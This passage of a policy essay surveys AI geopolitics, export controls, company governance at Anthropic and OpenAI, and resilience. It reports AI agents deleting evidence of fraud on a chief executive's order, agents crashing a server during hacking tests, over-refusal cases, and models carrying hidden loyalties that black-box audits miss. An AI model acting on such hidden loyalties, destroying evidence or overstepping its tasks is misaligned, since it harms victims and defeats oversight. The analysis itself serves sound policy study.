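Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure without defining "devastating", and nobody has taken down the power grid. They also expect talks between governments to make the line clearer, and early, mild sabotage to show where it is if the talks fail. This is a fair point about vagueness, but the automation of research is harder to notice than a blackout because it is a trend that happens mostly inside private companies, which have trouble measuring it themselves.

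That makes timely detection the harder condition. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, tested the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He fears that a recursion could run too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between full automation and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time.

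A state can use the time it has to respond only if it knows that its rival has started to speed up. METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much the company had sped up, and a foreign spy agency would have to make that estimate without the company's cooperation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state that can't tell whether a rival has crossed the line can't credibly threaten to punish it for doing so, and therefore can't use that threat to obtain inspections.

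Poor information is also dangerous in itself. In March 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND gave the first detailed criticism of MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this effect, and that MAIM at least adds warnings and steps. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a government that has announced a policy of sabotage will find it harder to ignore a false alarm.

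### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently easy targets. A frontier model needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Abecassis doubts this is enough. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and restart from a saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites with different equipment and operators, who can cut the power when an attack begins. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

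In the war games that Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

An attack that only slows a rival may be enough for the attacker. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, so an attack that delayed American companies by six months would almost close the gap. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that a state has reason to fear the size of a rival's lead, not the rival's ability as such. On that view, stealing a model's weights also counts as a maiming attack. The Americans could retaliate in kind and restore their lead, which would put the two countries in the situation of the war games.

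The attacker also has to be willing to risk retaliation. In 2018 the American government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough non-nuclear attack, and Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. There is some historical support for this. American officials considered destroying China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but did not attack, although China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with before its first test in October 1964.

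Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out what leaders would have to believe before starting a war over AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes its main conclusion in *Import AI 430* (2025). Leaders would have to believe that AGI was about to shift power decisively and permanently, leaving them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent this without setting off a general war just as likely to destroy them. Few governments would ever believe all of this at once, so a preventive war looks unlikely. For the same reason, MAIM's threat is weak for most of the race and becomes strong only near the end, when everyone is most frightened.

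### Safety after backing down

If the United States gave in to a threat of sabotage and stopped its most advanced AI work while China carried on, it would have done better to risk the sabotage. Rehman and colleagues add that stopping is about as bad for a government as being attacked, since it loses the project either way, so even a believable threat might not persuade it to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. If states tie the worst threats to the riskiest methods, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. It also has to spend money protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research. And a rival that ignores every warning has shown its intentions. The incentive to choose safer methods is valuable because an intelligence recursion is also a plausible way for a developer to lose control of its AI.

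In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney thinks that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI. China would have to prove that it was keeping to them. A standoff could therefore begin without an agreement, but it could not last many years without the inspections an agreement would require. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this when they say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification.

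Delaney also estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. They are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still think the full sequence is unlikely.

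Supporters of deterrence by sabotage would build data centres in remote places, to limit the deaths sabotage causes, and leave them without the strongest security against foreign states, to keep it possible. Mazarr, a critic, would instead hide, disperse and protect them, and have both governments promise not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller, also of RAND, takes a similar position. Deliberately weak security looks especially unattractive after the Hugging Face break-in, because weaknesses left for Chinese hackers may also let in thieves and escaped AI agents.

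Abecassis would keep the threat but set the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Rivals can see both, so nobody has to judge how capable a model is. But governments would also hold back a lot of useful AI.

### How export controls buy time

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters hope this will keep Chinese developers far enough behind for American companies to use part of their lead to work on safety. Amodei relies on this reasoning in his case for pacing. He and Mowshowitz argue that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

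A rough calculation shows how long a shortage of chips could delay a rival. Suppose a Chinese company knows the same methods as an American one but has less computing power. It can match the American model only once algorithmic progress has reduced the compute required to the amount it has. The table uses the slowest and fastest estimates of that progress, in which the compute required falls by a factor of 3 or 60 each year.

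| Chinese compute compared with American | Delay at 3 times a year | Delay at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 2 months |
| A fifth | 18 months | 5 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 7 months |

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's known AI supercomputers and China had 15%, a fifth as much. For that ratio, the table gives a delay of 5 to 18 months. ChinaTalk estimates the real gap at six to seven months, near the bottom of that range, and the gap without copying from American companies at 13 to 14 months, nearer the top. These figures fit the idea that chips hold China back and that copying recovers about half of the delay, but the range is too wide to prove it.

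The table also shows that chip controls delay rivals less when algorithms improve quickly. If AI speeds up AI research, a chip shortage may delay the discovery of new methods, but each leaked method will help a company with few chips more than a leaked method does today.

### What has happened to Chinese models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, first shown four months earlier. Many Americans concluded that the chip controls had failed. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the United States should collaborate with China, while Amodei took R1 as a reason for tighter controls.

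R1 was a poor test of the export rules. DeepSeek trained its base model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down just enough to sell legally in China and that Washington did not ban until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A few weeks after R1 appeared, DeepSeek had so few chips to spare that it temporarily stopped business customers from adding credit to their accounts.

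Almost two years later the gap has neither closed nor become very wide. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, are four to ten months behind the leading models, depending on the test. Chinese companies can still train very large models, such as Kimi K3. Nobody knows how much further along they would be without the controls, and we can't find out from a simple before-and-after comparison.

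Smugglers have also brought chips into China, and Chinese companies rent others abroad. The US government has applied the controls inconsistently. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, another chip designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July and later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200. The evidence from these years is therefore mostly about half-enforced controls, and it doesn't show that strict ones would have no effect.

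Chips may matter more from now on than they did for R1. A company that uses AI agents as researchers needs chips to run them as well as to train the next model, so a country with a fifth of the chips can run about a fifth as many agents. Copying a rival's published methods doesn't make up for that shortage.

### The bills Amodei supports

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei asks Congress for three measures, each addressing a different weakness in the controls. Mowshowitz also supports them.

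- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China as strictly as the United States does.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. A president could no longer loosen the rules alone, as Trump did with the H200.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming where they are, which would make smuggling harder to hide.

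The MATCH Act would probably matter most in the long run, because blocking a machine and its spare parts denies China all the chips the machine would have made, rather than a single chip. The act also depends on foreign governments, whose companies would lose sales. None of the three measures would stop Chinese companies from learning from the outputs of American models.

### Whether controls provoke the race

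Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing as both refusing to slow down and slowing down competitors. A Chinese official could reasonably see the chip controls as racing in this sense, and both *Qiushi* and *Global Times* have criticised them.

China can retaliate against export controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In October China announced sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, which makers of chips, cars and weapons need. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

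In an older and more alarming case, the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan, which had reserves for perhaps two years, attacked Pearl Harbor that December. China's position is less desperate, since its existing chips will run for years and it makes some of its own. The comparison would be closer if its leaders decided they were about to lose everything because of the chip shortage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's claim that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" to explain why a rival would consider sabotage. If MAIM's supporters are right about what states fear, chip controls that widen the lead give China more reason to attack.

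The controls may also backfire. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called them a failure in May 2025, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He has an interest in selling chips to China, but Beijing's actions fit his claim. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, officials there discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. If China made all its own chips, other governments would lose the control over the supply chain that the hardwired pause depends on.

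This objection is stronger against restrictions on chips than against restrictions on chipmaking machines. Selling China chips keeps it dependent but immediately gives it more computing power, whereas withholding the machines slows its attempt to become independent. Beijing was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls made an existing aim more urgent.

Washington could make its chip export controls less provocative by saying what would end them. If it offered to relax them in return for a chip registry and inspections, China would have something to gain from accepting limits. So far, Washington has relaxed them in return for other things. Trump, for example, agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China on the condition that the US government receive a quarter of the revenue.

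## Dividing power over AI, and whether safety rules concentrate it

Export controls affect which country has the strongest AI, but not who controls it inside that country. The remedies for concentrated power aim to ensure that a president, general or chief executive still needs other people's consent. Some change how companies train models, and others change who owns the companies. Several conflict with the safety rules that other campaigners want.

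### Models that refuse to help

When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused to carry out orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. It supports a similar safeguard called law-following AI, in which developers train government AI systems to obey the law and not just their instructions.

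Anthropic has put something similar in the constitution it uses to train Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the passage, which says Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

Models do not yet reliably refuse harmful orders. In an experiment reported in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive ordered AI agents to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. GPT-5.2 sent an urgent warning that an injured employee might be in the basement. Other agents deleted the messages, some after reasoning explicitly about the crimes.

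Models can also refuse too much. In a case from *Blind Refusal* (2026), a volunteer who left water in the desert for refugees asked how to disable a truck's GPS tracker, because a new law treated the water as help for illegal entry. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking refused. The paper counts this as a mistake on the grounds that the law had lost its moral authority. Many people would disagree, and few would want a model to decide which laws deserve obedience. A law-following AI would have to judge only what is legal, but lawyers disagree about that too, and the commanders in Seoul had only hours to decide.

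Training models to refuse harmful orders, but never to sabotage their owners, would be safer. An AI that refuses an order leaves people in charge, while one that sabotages its owner for good reasons looks much like one that has escaped control. But whoever holds the weights can train the refusals out, and a plotter can split a job into parts that each look harmless. Lawfare has also published an article questioning where a private company gets the authority to write a constitution for its models. For models that run parts of a government, a legislature could write the basic rules and make it a crime to change them secretly.

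### Audits for hidden loyalties

A plotter inside an AI company would not need to remove a model's refusals if the model already had a hidden loyalty to the plotter. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already give open-weight models loyalties that black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question the model, do not detect.

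Suppose a loyalty affects one conversation in a million. An auditor who tried 10,000 random conversations would have about a 1% chance of encountering it, and would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. The auditor would also have to recognise it. A loyalty that appeared only after a secret phrase would be even harder to find.

Auditors do better when they have more access to a model. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with the model's weights and training data found it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. An army that buys a model therefore has good reason to insist that independent auditors see both.

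The army must then check that the model it runs is the one the auditors examined. It can do this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. A matching fingerprint shows only that the model is the same, so it does not protect against a loyalty the auditors missed.

### Sharing access to the strongest systems

A loyal and lawful model can still give too much power to the only people allowed to use it. According to Forethought, a recent executive order gives some parts of the US government frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Legislatures often lack access to such systems and the skills to oversee them. AI companies often cannot monitor how officials use a model either, because government contracts forbid them to keep any data on it.

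Forethought wants Congress and the courts to use advanced AI themselves. It also wants agencies to log their use of AI in records they must preserve, and congressional auditors to examine military and intelligence uses. AI could make some of this oversight easier, because software leaves a record of each step, which officials often fail to do.

A stricter safeguard requires several people to approve dangerous uses. Suppose a system needs approval from three of five officials, and each has a 20% chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three join is about 6%, compared with 20% if one official could act alone. The calculation fails if one president appoints all five. Congress, the courts and the opposition should therefore choose some of them, although that would make the system slower in a real emergency.

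Power can also be shared among companies. A company that tried to seize control would face others with models nearly as good, and a government could turn to a competitor if one supplier tried to dictate terms. But more competitors usually make a race more dangerous, and competition between suppliers does little to restrain a government that buys from all of them.

A single international project would end the race, and no member country could use it to dominate the others as long as its voting rules held. But no organisation outside the project would be strong enough to check it. Intelsat, the international body set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a modest precedent for shared control. The United States began with about 61% of the votes and later accepted a limit of 40% for any member. It gave up that control when the technology was already in use and the stakes were commercial.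 A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage would find it much harder to do the same.

### A share of the profits

If AI replaces most workers, the public will need income from AI as well as influence over it. OpenAI's history shows how much that income can depend on the terms of ownership. When OpenAI took outside investment in 2019, it limited how much each investor could earn. Microsoft's limit was 100 times its initial investment, and any returns above the limits would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. The company removed the limits when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares.

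Suppose investors had put in $10 billion in total, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, and the nonprofit held the 2% stake reported in 2023. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would receive about $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive about $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The old terms give the nonprofit more once total payouts exceed about $1.3 trillion. The public therefore gains from the change if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but loses a great deal if it builds the kind of AI that would make most people depend on the payments.

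The new terms could also affect safety. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal experts, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees, notes that the foundation will get extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group fears this will make the foundation favour speed when caution would be better.

Even a generous payment gives people little power if politicians can cancel it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. A constitutional right to a share would be harder to take away, though someone would still have to enforce it.

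### Who can say no at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must consider society's interests as well as shareholders'. Because the board decides how to weigh these interests, as a scholar of nonprofits explains in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, the important question is who chooses the board.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
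| Who appoints directors | An independent trust appoints four of seven | The foundation appoints all of them |
| Other shareholder votes | Seven founders hold 50.1% | The foundation received 26% of the shares in 2025 |
| Explicit power to halt a release | The trust has none | The foundation's safety committee has it |
| Outside enforcement | Mainly shareholders | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |

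Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The founders control a single special share that always carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters outside the trust's control, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, so outside shareholders could not outvote them even by voting together. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, and any four can decide, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

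This arrangement protects Anthropic well against investors who want a quick profit from a risky model. Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that it also spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk has a voting majority. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, but they will keep their votes when they do, because the special share has no financial value.

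The arrangement is weaker if the danger comes from Anthropic's own leaders. The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with people who would. That might work in a dispute lasting months, but a chief executive who misused an internal model could do the damage in days, and the trustees might not hear about it in time.

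It is not clear who would make the final decision on releasing a dangerous Anthropic model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule leaving the decision to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trust less independent.

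KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has also used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She is a founder and Dario Amodei's sister. None of this suggests a plot, but if the founders and trustees agreed on a bad decision, nobody else in the structure could stop them.

### OpenAI's foundation

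OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but it needed the staff to accept the decision. When it dismissed him on 17 November 2023, employees revolted and investors applied pressure. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust and not a dispute about safety. In a company where AI did most of the work, the staff would have much less say. That would make it easier for a good board to remove a reckless leader, but also for a bad leader to ignore everyone else.

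The 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI's foundation more specific powers. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not profits. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance.

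Critics doubt that OpenAI's foundation is independent of the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, all except Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. He doesn't expect anything crazy soon, but thinks such arrangements have to work for decades, after the current directors have left.

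The Hugging Face break-in was a difficult test for the committee. OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to support its part-time members. Being able to block releases would not have prevented the break-in, because the main model was for internal use. The committee also oversees how the company develops its models, but that helps only if someone tells the committee what is happening.

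Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in a year. The foundation owned 26% of the shares in 2025, so if votes follow shares, removing a director without its support would take nine in ten of the other shareholders' votes. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warns that a special share lets the foundation control the board even if it sells its stake. The special share would protect its right to appoint directors, but after a sale the other shareholders could dismiss them more easily.

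LAist reported that a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted the state to move OpenAI's assets to an entirely independent organisation. That would have removed the conflict of interest, but it might have left the new organisation with money and no control unless it kept the right to appoint the board. One advantage of the present structure over Anthropic's is that elected attorneys general can go to court if the foundation neglects its duties.

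### Licences and captured regulators

Company structures are voluntary, so many people want governments to set the rules. Others fear that those rules would themselves concentrate power. Derek Levine argues in Asia Times that the answer is to stop control of AI from becoming too concentrated, mainly through competition, rather than to slow AI down.

Licensing favours large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If tests, audits and paperwork cost $20 million per model, they add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $20 million one. Requiring licences only above a high threshold would solve most of this problem, since it would exempt everyone except companies that can easily pay. Regulators would have to keep the threshold close to the frontier, and officials worried about small models will always be tempted to lower it.

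American aviation shows how badly licensing can go. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic airlines and approved none, which suited the existing airlines. Congress ended the board's control over entry in 1978, but a separate agency kept regulating safety, and new airlines had to meet its standards. The board did harm because it could decide whether the country needed another airline. An AI regulator should therefore be able to decide whether a model is safe, but not whether the market needs it.

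A regulator with the power to stop AI would also be useful to a government that wanted to favour its friends. A right to appeal against the regulator's decisions gives less protection if the courts are secret. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance refused only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, although officials often changed their requests to satisfy it. It normally hears only the government's side, so a court that reviews AI decisions would need someone to argue against the regulator.

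Companies can concentrate power by being careful, even without a regulator. Anthropic's halt to general releases of new frontier models keeps the strongest ones away from criminals, but it may also leave the company's own staff with tools that nobody else can match. Inspectors inside the company therefore become more important the longer it holds a model back.

### The vulnerable world

The best-known argument for much stronger control is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

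Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A few people among millions would have done it, and cities could not have survived. He concludes that a world where such an invention is possible can be safe only if it escapes what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, the world has no effective way to solve problems that require every country to cooperate, and some people want to cause destruction.

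Bostrom's extreme remedy is a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond at once. He argues that if a black ball exists, even a system this alarming might be better than the alternative. He recognises that despots could abuse it, and he does not call for building it now.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against non-proliferation, which means limiting the number of people and organisations that can have powerful AI. They expect the limits to fail because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that limits would create single points of failure. If everyone relied on two or three models, one flaw could affect everyone, and the capture of one company would have much larger effects. They would instead work on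 making society better at withstanding attacks.

The dispute depends partly on which AI ability is at issue. Bostrom's argument fits software attacks poorly, because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws, though they often do so too slowly. A pathogen that a novice could make at home would be much closer to his example, since vaccines take months and a virus can cross the world in days. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a general limit on AI, but weaker against a narrow limit on help with biological weapons.

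People who oppose surveillance also have a reason to support some limits early. As long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips, inspectors can monitor data centres and leave individuals alone. Once anyone can run such a model at home, controlling it requires monitoring individuals. A chip registry is a small intrusion that could make that much larger one unnecessary.

That argument works only for a limited time, because algorithmic progress would eventually push inspectors enforcing a permanent compute limit towards monitoring researchers' homes and conversations. An expiry date would force governments to decide openly whether to go that far. But expiry dates are not very reliable. Congress set the law that the National Security Agency later used to collect Americans' phone records to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed it several times before it lapsed in 2020. The Non-Proliferation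 Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Requiring a two-thirds vote for renewal would make a rule more likely to end, but it might end while the danger was still growing.

### Whether to publish the weights

The choice between spreading power and keeping control is clearest with open weights. Suppose a developer finds out two months after a release that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. It can cut off access that day if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights. But if a government orders every AI company to stop serving the opposition, opposition members would lose access to closed models at once and keep any weights they had downloaded.

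Having only a few developers makes AI easier to supervise but also easier to abuse, because a government that can enforce a safety rule by calling five companies can enforce a politically motivated order the same way.

Governments could let companies publish model weights by default, but first require tests for the few abilities that are slow to defend against, mainly biological ones. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards first, because some users will remove them. If companies waited a year after a model's first release to publish its weights, security teams could use the model to repair software before attackers could run it unsupervised. Developers could give universities, courts and foreign governments monitored access to models that failed the tests, so that the strongest systems were not available only to their makers.

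This compromise seems better than publishing everything or banning open models, because a mistaken delay postpones wider use by some months, while a model published by mistake can't be taken back. But monitored access protects less well against a coup than a downloaded copy does, since the government or company in charge can withdraw it when it is most needed. An American rule alone would also cover few of the best open models, which mostly come from China.

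## Preparing society instead of restraining development

If capable models will spread whatever governments do, one remaining option is resilience, which means making it harder to cause damage with them and easier to recover. People who prioritize resilience point out that attackers need more than a model to do harm. A hacker needs a server with an unrepaired flaw, a terrorist needs materials and a laboratory, and a fraudster needs a bank that will release the money. Defenders can act at each of these points, and most of these defenses work whichever model the attacker used.

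Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare resilience to the seat belts, crash tests and driving licences that made cars safe enough for widespread use. Researchers at RAND (2026) want resilience to be the central goal of AI policy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post about research by Bernardi and colleagues, sorts responses into avoidance, defence and remedy. Remedies work only after the harm, such as a city's ability to restart its power supply after a total blackout or a country's willingness to rerun an election swung by a faked video.

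### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for resilience is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that also opposes limiting who can have powerful AI. It distinguishes AI methods, which determine what a model can do, from the products people build with them and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A better method can appear suddenly, but adoption usually takes decades. Electricity's productivity gains took nearly 40 years to show up after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

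Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If institutions respond to such failures by adopting AI more cautiously, society has time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that training models to refuse is a poor defense against misuse, because the harmful part of the plan is outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so refusals will either block honest users or fail to stop determined criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters.

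Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that slow adoption does not hold back attackers. Their argument about attackers depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. They point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download. Defenders gained more from these tools because they could examine their own systems more closely than any outsider could.

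The prediction that AI would be adopted carefully has also held up unevenly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. While hospitals were failing to find a good sepsis tool, a study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

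### What changed by November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised parts of their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL and place it on a chart with two axes. The axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many AI chief executives, and some of their fiercest critics, score high on the first axis and low on the second. People who want technology to fit existing professions and institutions do the reverse. The missing quadrant is for people who score high on both.

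Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask how regulators could make testing faster.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact, because its benefits and risks came mainly from its use. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Narayanan and Kapoor have also become less optimistic about society's readiness. In a 2025 slide presentation with the same title as the essay, Narayanan summed up preparations for catastrophic risk as "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 article calls resilience the most neglected defence.

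They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They did not mean "normal" to suggest that AI is trivial, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had been distinctive enough. Even so, the change in their view matters for policy, because if abilities are improving quickly and defences are neglected, a country that expected decades to prepare may have much less time.

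### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants researchers and funders to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that help defenders more than attackers. A city that cleans its indoor air before someone releases a new virus will suffer less than one that starts afterwards. He calls this approach d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Fortune (2023) described his first essay on the subject, "My techno-optimism", as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

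In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) reviewed progress in defences against biological, physical, digital and information attacks. His examples include open-source vaccines and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. He wants defences to be decentralised because a central protector would itself be very powerful. However, companies tend to invest too little in defences such as cleaner air and safer free software, because these benefit everyone, including people who don't pay.

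Buterin, a well-known advocate of building defences first, didn't think they would be enough for superintelligence, which he thought could arrive in as little as five years. "We can't just accelerate the good," he wrote, as quoted by Bitcoinist. According to Coinlive, he also proposed legal liability for the developers, deployers and users of AI that causes harm, and a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial AI hardware so that governments could slow AI down.

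### Software security in 2026

Software security is the best test so far of whether defenders can keep up, because AI already finds flaws in large numbers and researchers count them. Companies and researchers recorded 48,196 flaws in 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat*. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that in mid-2026 forecasters raised their estimate for the year by 46%, to about 66,000. The French site Clubic reported in November that the total had already passed 100,000.

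Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI had been exploited. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025.

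These figures contradict the most alarming headlines, but the number of exploited flaws will still rise if their share holds steady while the total grows. If the share stays at 1.4%, about 1,400 of every 100,000 flaws would be exploited. At 1.9%, the number for 2025 would have been about 900. Attackers also have cheaper tools than before, because open models can now turn published fixes into working attacks.

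Defenders find software flaws much faster than they fix them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, had produced more than 23,000 findings by the time of VulnCheck's mid-year report, but only 126 had become published records. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of these flaws had been fixed. Some of the rest were probably recent, and a maintainer may be one volunteer with a full-time job.

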